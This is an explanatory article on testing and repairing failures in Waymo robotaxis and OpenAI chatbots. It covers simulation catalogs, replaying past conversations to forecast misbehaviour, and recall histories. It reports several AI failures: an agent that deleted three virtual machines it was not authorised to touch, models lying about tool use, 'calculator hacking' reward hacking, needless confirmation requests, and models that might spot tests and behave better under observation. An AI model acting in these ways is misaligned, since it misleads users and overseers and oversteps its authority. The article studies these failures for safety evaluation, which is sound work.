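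The result of 52 out of 52 includes crashes that take no special skill to avoid. Scanlon and colleagues report that in 12 of the intersection cases, the original driver had run a red light, so a car that stops at red lights would avoid those crashes. The result also does not rule out failures in other cases. If the 52 cases were a random sample, a true failure rate of almost 6% would still produce no failures about one time in 20.

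A more important limitation is that crashes involving human drivers reflect human mistakes. Software that never drives drunk or runs a red light can still create danger in ways that people rarely do, and old human crashes would not reveal those dangers. The researchers acknowledge that their cases may not represent the crashes automated cars would have if widely deployed.

### Testing against an attentive human

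Waymo's collision avoidance tests use a larger set of scenarios. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes these tests as one of several checks on the company's software. Kusano and colleagues explain the version that Waymo ran before it began driverless passenger service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The reference driver is a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober person who never looks away from the danger, which no real driver manages all the time.

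The tests had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. Waymo required its software to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group, so good results with cars could not offset poor ones with cyclists. The software passed, but Waymo chooses NIEON's reaction time and so partly sets the difficulty of its own test. Waymo used a faster-reacting model for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

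To see how complete the catalog was, the researchers reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed test drivers' takeovers. The catalog did not cover 106 of them (25%), and Waymo added scenarios for these. Of the 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. After years of testing, real driving still revealed many variations of this ordinary manoeuvre that were missing from the catalog.

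Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software, using soft mannequins that the car could hit safely. Waymo required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happened on the track. This check is useful for scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, but Waymo could not crash into other cars in the same way, and 52% of the scenarios involved vehicles.

Test scores sometimes need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one, although it braked harder and earlier. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, and because the software still met the criterion, the company made no change.

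*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo with NIEON in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes. Waymo prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The paper appeared in April 2026, but Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% figure in 2022, so the results are not evidence about Waymo's current software.

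The collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that other road users start, so they miss errors where the Waymo itself creates the danger, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus. Waymo uses other methods to find those errors, including replaying large amounts of past driving with new software. The tests also don't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so passing them does not imply a particular crash rate.

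### Generating what the sensors would have seen

Camera images and laser measurements have the same problem as recorded road users. They show the scene from where the car was, so if the new software steers a metre to the left, the simulator has to produce the view from there.

A simple alternative is open-loop testing, in which the software proposes a path but the recording continues unchanged. In closed-loop testing, the simulated car follows the proposed path, and the software has to plan again from wherever the car ends up. *RealEngine* (2025), which describes a simulator that redraws the sensor data at each step, found that several driving programs scored lower in closed-loop tests than in open-loop ones. Their successive plans were often inconsistent, which matters less when the car doesn't follow them.

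Simulators can reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from recorded images, but the images degrade if the car moves too far from its original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. Waymo (2026) describes a model that generates the missing views. The Waymo World Model, announced in February, adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive environments, to produce matching camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements the cars use.

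Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, the traffic lights or other road users' behaviour, and can change the weather by describing it in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the sensor data a Waymo would have recorded. For the truck at the stop sign, engineers could use the model to simulate what the car's sensors would detect at night or in rain, at each speed in the table.

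Waymo says the model stays realistic on new routes but gives no measurements to support this. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo cites internal benchmarks, while Waabi, another self-driving company, claims a realism score of 99.7% from its own paired tests of real and simulated driving. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated tests. Even a simulator with a very high overall score could be inaccurate in rare scenes, because there are few real recordings to compare them with.

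Generated scenes can also mislead a search for dangerous cases. *WM-Cov* (2026) tested ways of selecting scenarios from sets with a known share of artifacts, which are faults created by the simulator. When artifacts made up 10% of the candidates, they made up 28% of the scenarios selected as riskiest. When they made up 55% of the candidates, they made up 76% of that selection. This is probably because a glitch, such as a car appearing from nowhere, looks extremely dangerous. *WM-Cov*'s own selection method chose no artifacts in these tests. In a separate experiment, 304 of 360 requested simulations ran in full, and the other 56 were only partly usable.

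### What the logs leave out

Mining the logs can recover only events that the car recorded and that a person or a rule can recognise. A search can miss a smooth drive down a closed lane, just as onboard triggers do. Once somebody reports such a drive, engineers can look for others in older logs, if the company has kept those logs.

Waymo's check of its catalog also depended on people noticing danger. All 419 events it reviewed began with a test driver taking over, so it could not include mistakes the drivers failed to notice. The check becomes harder to repeat as a company removes its test drivers, because driverless cars have no one to take over.

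Logs also contain little information about roads where the cars have not driven. Before starting service in San Francisco, Waymo sent out cars with test drivers and found 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Serious conflicts were too rare to collect directly, so engineers used measurements like this to decide which scenarios to add. For example, they staged one pedestrian breaking out of a crowd and another jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

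None of the three Waymo studies from 2020 to 2022 covered freeways. The two Phoenix-area studies covered roads with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, and the San Francisco tests, up to 30. So their results offer little evidence about a construction zone at freeway speed.

A world model can generate places and events that no Waymo has encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, but someone has to think to request them, and the driving software then has to handle them. Waymo's February announcement included a simulation of a flooded residential street, but three months later flooded roads were one of the problems that led to its first freeway pause.

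## Can past conversations be replayed to test a new model?

Chatbot developers can also replay their logs. In deployment simulation, a new model receives the openings of real past conversations and writes its own replies, which the developer checks for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this method can forecast how often OpenAI's models will misbehave after release. Replays are easier to set up for ordinary chat than for cars, because most of what the model responds to is text that OpenAI has already stored.

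### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It cuts off each conversation right after the chosen message, leaving a conversation prefix. The candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, then writes the next reply. For the Excel macro, the prefix would end with the user's request for code to delete selected data. The candidate would write its own macro without the old model's code or the user's complaint in the conversation.

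An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not recorded before. OpenAI adds any that the audit finds to a list and writes a grader for each item, a set of instructions for a language model that labels replies. It then freezes the graders and runs them on the replies. The rate at which a grader flags replies, such as 20 in 100,000, is the forecast for the new model after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the rates.

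Freezing the graders keeps the forecast and measured rates comparable, but the graders also keep missing the same kinds of failures. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It tracked 20 categories, of which eleven cover forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use.

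### How accurate the forecasts were

Developers already test new models on deliberately difficult prompts, including real ones that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI has such prompts for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases across the three model changes. In 13 cases, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

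The replay did better only on these larger changes. In the other 14 cases, it was right eight times and the difficult prompts were right nine times. Among the larger changes, three of the six that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change. A larger or harder set of them might have narrowed the gap.

The forecast rates were often close to the actual ones, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. Across 60 forecasts, they had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay. Assuming that every rate would stay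 the same as for GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

Williams and colleagues used the assumption that rates would not change as their main baseline. The replay was closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the comparison favoured the replay, but only because the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The replay was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. However, an assumption of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and a developer cannot know in advance which ones they will be.

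The replay's estimates were also more accurate than those based on difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had found and corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They had also revised the replay's forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the results. With the forecasts they registered before release, the p-value was 0.13. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are even weaker evidence because they were made retrospectively.

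The averages hide large differences between categories, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Behaviour | Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 | Forecast from the replay | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
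| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best evidence for the method. Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the replay predicted. But the replay also predicted that made-up facts would become half as common, and they became more common instead. Before release, a developer would have had no obvious reason to trust one forecast more than the other.

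### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model gives the correct answer, 397.8, but the user may wrongly think it comes from a web source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the training was meant to encourage.

Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the failure when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. One case does not show how many rarer or subtler failures an audit would miss. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000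 messages.

Replay was also better at finding the failure than at predicting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the study's largest error for that model. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when it had become three times as common.

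### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, collected after release. The model and the kind of conversation are then the same as in real use, so any difference between the replayed and actual rates must come from the replay environment or chance. Comparing this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, shows the effect of the older prefixes.

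The two errors can cancel out. If a faulty environment halves a behaviour's rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will be right by accident. For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

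The age of the prefixes may matter more when a product changes. If OpenAI adds a tool that can book flights, last month's conversations will contain few requests that would lead the model to use it. Rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same, so the researchers now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

Removing personal information from the conversations can also distort the results. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, the replay showed an increase in made-up facts. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details had caused some replies to be flagged wrongly, and that this might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

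For its later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed past conversations with both the old and the new model and compared the two simulated rates, so that an error affecting both equally would cancel out. From this comparison, it predicted, for example, that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI reported four changes as significant, using a threshold that gave each unchanged category up to a 10% chance of being flagged. With so many categories, one or two of the four changes could be due to chance.

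When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This suggests that the environment had become fairly realistic for most categories. But OpenAI had changed its system so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. That comparison is the last step of the method and is meant to show whether the forecasts can be trusted.

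### Why models seldom recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. To see how recognisable replays are, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests.

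The conventional tests were easy to recognise by features such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py". A replay has few such clues because the user's messages come from a real person who wanted help. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The researchers also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone might oversee or grade it. Such signs appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays, compared with 62% to 76% of tests designed to provoke scheming or reward hacking. These results cover only GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. A later model might detect traces of the replay that GPT-5.2 missed, such as gaps where OpenAI had removed personal details.

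### Replaying agents that use tools

Conversations with coding agents are harder to replay because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites or other systems. Those systems may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate each tool's response. The simulator can consult the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same result as before. It also has a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services.

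The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A separate model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A result near 50% shows only that this discriminator could not tell the two apart. For its replays of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI used that newer model as the discriminator, and the simulated version won 42% of the time. The original conversation is also less useful if the new agent takes a very different route, which may be just when it does something new and harmful. Driving simulators have a similar weakness when the car leaves its recorded path.

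Some evidence suggests that the agent replays predict real behaviour. They predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff using the model. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made the model's behaviour easier to predict.

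### What a single reply leaves out

Recorded road users in a driving replay can't react to the car, which can produce false collisions. The chat replay avoids false results of this kind by stopping after one reply, but it misses failures that depend on what the user would have done next.

In the conversation about the earthquake, for example, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer and then defended it against the user's objections. Replaying the conversation from the first question would show whether a new model also gives a wrong answer, while starting from a later message would show how it responds to an objection to the old model's mistake. Neither replay would show whether the new model defends its own mistakes.

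The old model's replies also shape every long prefix. If a new model flatters users slightly more in each reply, its conversations could drift in a direction the old model's never took. The replay would miss this drift because it always returns to the old model's conversation. Open-loop tests of driving software have the same limitation.

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But their graders label only the final reply, so the result is weak evidence about failures that build up gradually.

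In separate tests, OpenAI uses simulated users who react to the model's replies, much as road users react to the car in some driving simulations. In these tests, 99% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies about mental health and 86% of its replies about self-harm complied with OpenAI's policies. These tests, like some of OpenAI's others, are deliberately difficult, so they do not measure failure rates in ordinary use.

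### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

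Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though its conversations predate the failure. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected to agents and tools as in the others. WildChat has little material of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

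Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which can contain evidence that a false answer was not a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Outsiders also need access to the model, so they can run the test only after release unless the developer grants access early.

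Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 15 models from four developers 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public set of old ChatGPT conversations, and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. But an OpenAI model was judging its competitors. Sheahan and Carroll also had private traffic only for OpenAI's models, so they could not check whether WildChat predicts failures equally well for other companies' models.

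## Does a robotaxi software recall remove the failure it names?

After a company reproduces a failure and writes new software, it still has to find out whether the software works on the road. For robotaxis in the United States, part of this process is public, because a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and provide a remedy. In a software recall, the remedy is a change to the code. Waymo filed one recall in December 2025 over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, and another in June 2026 over how they behaved in freeway construction zones. In both cases, its cars repeated the behaviour after Waymo had installed the remedy.

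### A recall when the company owns every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Some owners never go, so defective cars can stay on the road even when the remedy is good. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update every car remotely within a couple of weeks, so the main doubt about its recalls is whether the remedy works.

The company first files a defect report describing the unsafe behaviour, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, the company can restrict where and when its cars drive until it can install one. If the failure continues after that, NHTSA can open a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

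A company can file a recall report before or after it completes the software fix. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall 23 days before it filed the report. When it reported the construction-zone defect to NHTSA on 17 June 2026, it only briefly outlined the remedy. It described the finished software on 2 July in an amended report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

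Limiting where robotaxis can drive does not, by itself, complete a recall. When Waymo filed a recall over flooded roads in May 2026, it had restricted where its cars could drive but was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA replied "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. Waymo has since said it would welcome more discussion of recall procedures for automated driving software, which companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

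The table lists some of the robotaxi software recalls since 2022.

| Company and date | Situation the software mishandled | What led to the recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2022 | A rounding error that looked like a mismatch in the car's location | The driving system shut down and the car hit a street sign | Corrected code |
| Cruise, 2024 | Braking with traffic close behind | Rear-end collisions and an NHTSA investigation | New software |
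| Waymo, May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers across a road | Minor collisions | New software |
| Waymo, December 2025 | A school bus stopped for children | Cars drove on too early, and police issued citations | New software |
| Waymo, May 2026 | A flooded lane on a faster road | One car slowed but kept going | Restrictions at first, with a final remedy to follow |
| Waymo, June 2026 | A freeway construction zone | 13 entries in April and May | New software and operational changes |
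| Waymo, November 2026 | A closed freeway lane | 11 entries in October and November | No freeway driving at first, with a final remedy to follow |
| Waymo, November 2026 | A police officer directing traffic, then hidden from view | A collision | New software |

The May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars, according to askhoma's *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, a repost of a WIRED article. Press reports differ on how many recalls Waymo has filed. The WIRED article calls the June 2026 recall the fourth since February 2024, while Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* calls it the sixth.

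### School buses

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. The car had approached from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA, it stopped, then turned left across the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm.

Waymo traced the behaviour to software it had released on 20 August. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify its own car as an obstruction while it waited for a school bus, and the car would then drive on to clear the way. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the older features had not caused this behaviour before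 the release.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

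Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers at these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving around schools at pickup and drop-off times. The district had argued in a letter that the updates were not working. Government Technology reports that the district described a video of a Waymo passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

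The district reported five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, but the installation wasn't finished until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the update yet. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* mentions an incident on 1 December, which is harder to explain this way because it came two weeks after Waymo's completion date. By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

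### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of those later violations had a very different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on video.

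The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, the car behind followed, and no one crashed.

The November remedy was meant to keep the car still in this situation. The car stayed still at first, then moved because a person gave it wrong information. The NTSB released this preliminary account in March, while investigators were still working on the probable cause.

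Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, which somewhat supports Waymo's view that people set a low standard here. But Waymo has not published its updated cars' rate of violations per school bus encounter, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. A high violation rate among human drivers wouldn't show that the recall worked, because the recall was supposed to stop a particular behaviour in Waymo's own cars.

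### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that "a majority" of the incidents identified in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA wants to assess the remedy and find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

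A majority of the violations could come after the remedy even if it prevented most of them, because the count also depends on how much the cars drove before and after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo's completion date. Almost a year passed between that date and the query, and the fleet grew. NHTSA put the fleet's mileage at about 2 million a week in October 2025, roughly half the figure for spring 2026. If the cars met seven times as many stopped school buses after the remedy as before it, a remedy that prevented 80% of violations would still leave 1.4 violations after the date for every one before.

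The query is therefore strong evidence that the remedy did not end the violations, but it shows little about how much the remedy reduced them. To measure the reduction, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and how many they passed illegally.

Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Several months without a citation in Austin would be encouraging if the bus cameras that caught the earlier violations there are still running. But citations don't cover every incident. The first event in Waymo's own chronology did not lead to one, and Waymo may not count California's notices of noncompliance as citations. School buses also make few stops during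 the summer holidays, which fall within the period since March.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo prepared for difficult freeway situations before it opened freeways to riders in November 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo varied simulated scenarios by changing the car's behaviour, other road users' actions and the surroundings. It also worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for driverless cars.

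In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active construction. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day.

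The report to NHTSA attributes the failure to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These two causes need different repairs, because better recognition of cones will not help a car that already recognises them but treats another hazard as more urgent.

Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars on 8 June and started installing new software on 16 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more if a car entered a zone anyway.

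The recall documents for the next failure list no entries before 1 October, which would mean about 14 weeks without one after the cars returned. That was weak evidence that the remedy worked. In the roughly 27 weeks between the start of freeway service for riders and 18 May, Waymo's cars had entered construction zones on three days, often several cars at once. If the remedy had done nothing and such days had continued at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 14 weeks would have been about one in five. Fleet growth would make the chance somewhat smaller.

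In the eight entries from 1 October to 6 November, the cars failed to correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo restricted its operations on 6 November to keep the cars away from closed lanes, but three more entered a construction area marked with cones on 9 November. Waymo added restrictions over the next two days, and California imposed its freeway ban on 11 November. The DMV noted that the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May, according to CBS News.

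At least six of the eleven autumn entries, three on 5 November and three on 9 November, involved construction zones, the situation the June remedy was meant to fix. The recall that Waymo filed on 19 November has a wider description than June's, which includes lanes closed for reasons other than construction, so some of the entries were arguably a new failure mode. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, which Rivers takes to be the entire driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November.

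### Flooded roads and hand signals

Waymo's other two recalls of 2026 involve cars that perceived the danger and then responded badly. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads, so a better water detector would not have fixed it.

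The hand-signal recall followed the 8 May collision, which happened after a Waymo lost sight of an officer who had told it to stop. Waymo began installing new software in mid-September and finished in early November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. It filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the collision. Waymo says it found no other collision related to the problem, so months could pass without another even if the update didn't work.

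### Why passing the stored test may not be enough

An engineer might turn the Atlanta video into a catalog entry in which a school bus has stopped with its lights flashing, and the car passes the test if it stays still until the lights go off and the stop arm retracts. The entry describes the situation and the correct behaviour, but a car can fail the test for many reasons, and each repair addresses only those that engineers know about.

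The Austin case shows how a simulated test can miss a failure. If the simulator leaves out remote assistance, or the simulated assistant always answers correctly, the car can pass from every angle and distance and still drive past a real bus after a human assistant wrongly answers "No". To catch this, engineers would need to simulate an assistant's mistake. They might require the car to keep waiting, or to ask a second person, if its own cameras still show an extended stop arm.

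Under that stricter rule, a car that disregarded a correct "No" could sit behind a parked bus and block the road. Cars request help because their own perception can be wrong. Waymo's June remedy for construction zones gave remote assistants a larger role, so their accuracy now matters on freeways too, and tests of the driving software alone would not measure that accuracy.

A catalog can also easily miss mistaken priorities, because they appear only when two demands conflict. In a simulated freeway with a closed lane and no other hazard, the software may stay out of the lane every time. The failure that Waymo described in May could require both a closed lane and another hazard for the car to avoid. Likewise, the school-bus error appeared when the software wrongly classified the car as an obstruction. A catalog entry with only the bus or only the cones might never produce the conflict.

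Correcting a priority can also cause the opposite error. A car that fails to move aside when it should could block an ambulance, and robotaxis in San Francisco have already blocked emergency responders. Engineers therefore need to rerun both the cases where the car was right to move and those where it should have stayed still.

The objects that mark a road closure also vary. The April entries in Phoenix involved ramp closure signs, those in May involved cones, and the autumn entries also involved patrol and construction vehicles. A person understands that all of these can close a road, but software that has learned to treat cones as a closure may not recognise a row of patrol cars as one. Passing the cone cases is therefore only limited evidence that it will handle the rest.

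### Repair and restriction

A repair changes how the car behaves in a situation, while a restriction narrows the operational design domain to keep the car out of that situation and leaves the defect in place. Restrictions are useful because a company can apply them long before engineers could write and test new software, as Waymo did on the day of the flood.

A restriction works only if the company can identify the conditions it wants to avoid. For floods, Waymo used weather-related controls and changed its maps to exclude higher-risk roads and times. The following month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reported. The freeway restriction of 6 November also failed within three days. Excluding all freeways is much more reliable, because the company needs to know only where the freeways are, but it also prevents many trips that the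 cars would have driven safely.

Restrictions on where driverless cars operate make it harder to tell whether a software repair works. While Waymo's driverless cars are off freeways, they can't enter closed freeway lanes, so the absence of such incidents isn't evidence that the software is fixed. Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but if a specialist takes over early, engineers may not see what the car would have done.

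The June remedy combined new software with operational changes meant to keep cars away from planned closures. If the operational changes kept the cars out of most construction zones during the summer, the new software had few chances to fail. To separate the two effects, Waymo would have to count how often its cars approached a closed lane and stayed out, as well as how often they drove in.

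## How are chatbot failures repaired, and do the repairs hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic run their chatbots on servers they control, so a repair can reach every user without anyone installing it. They often combine a fast repair that limits the harm with a slower one that addresses the cause.

| Repair | How it works | Typical speed | How widely it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | The developer edits the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | Hours | Wherever the model receives those instructions, but the underlying tendency remains |
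| Add or retrain a filter | A separate program blocks requests or replies that it classifies as harmful | Days or weeks | Often covers close variants, less often new kinds of attack |
| Train the model further | The developer rewards better replies or adds examples of them | Weeks or months | Potentially the widest, depending on the examples |
| Return to an earlier model | The service switches back to a version from before the failure | About a day | Removes everything the update introduced, including improvements |
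| Restrict access | Fewer people can use the model, or it loses some tools | Hours | Prevents only the uses that the restriction excludes |
| Add an evaluation | The developer tests later models for the failure | From the next release | Detects failures that resemble the test cases, but repairs nothing itself |

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless failure that needed several of these repairs. The training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to reward metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the metaphors spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

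But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which shows how little the instruction changed the model itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

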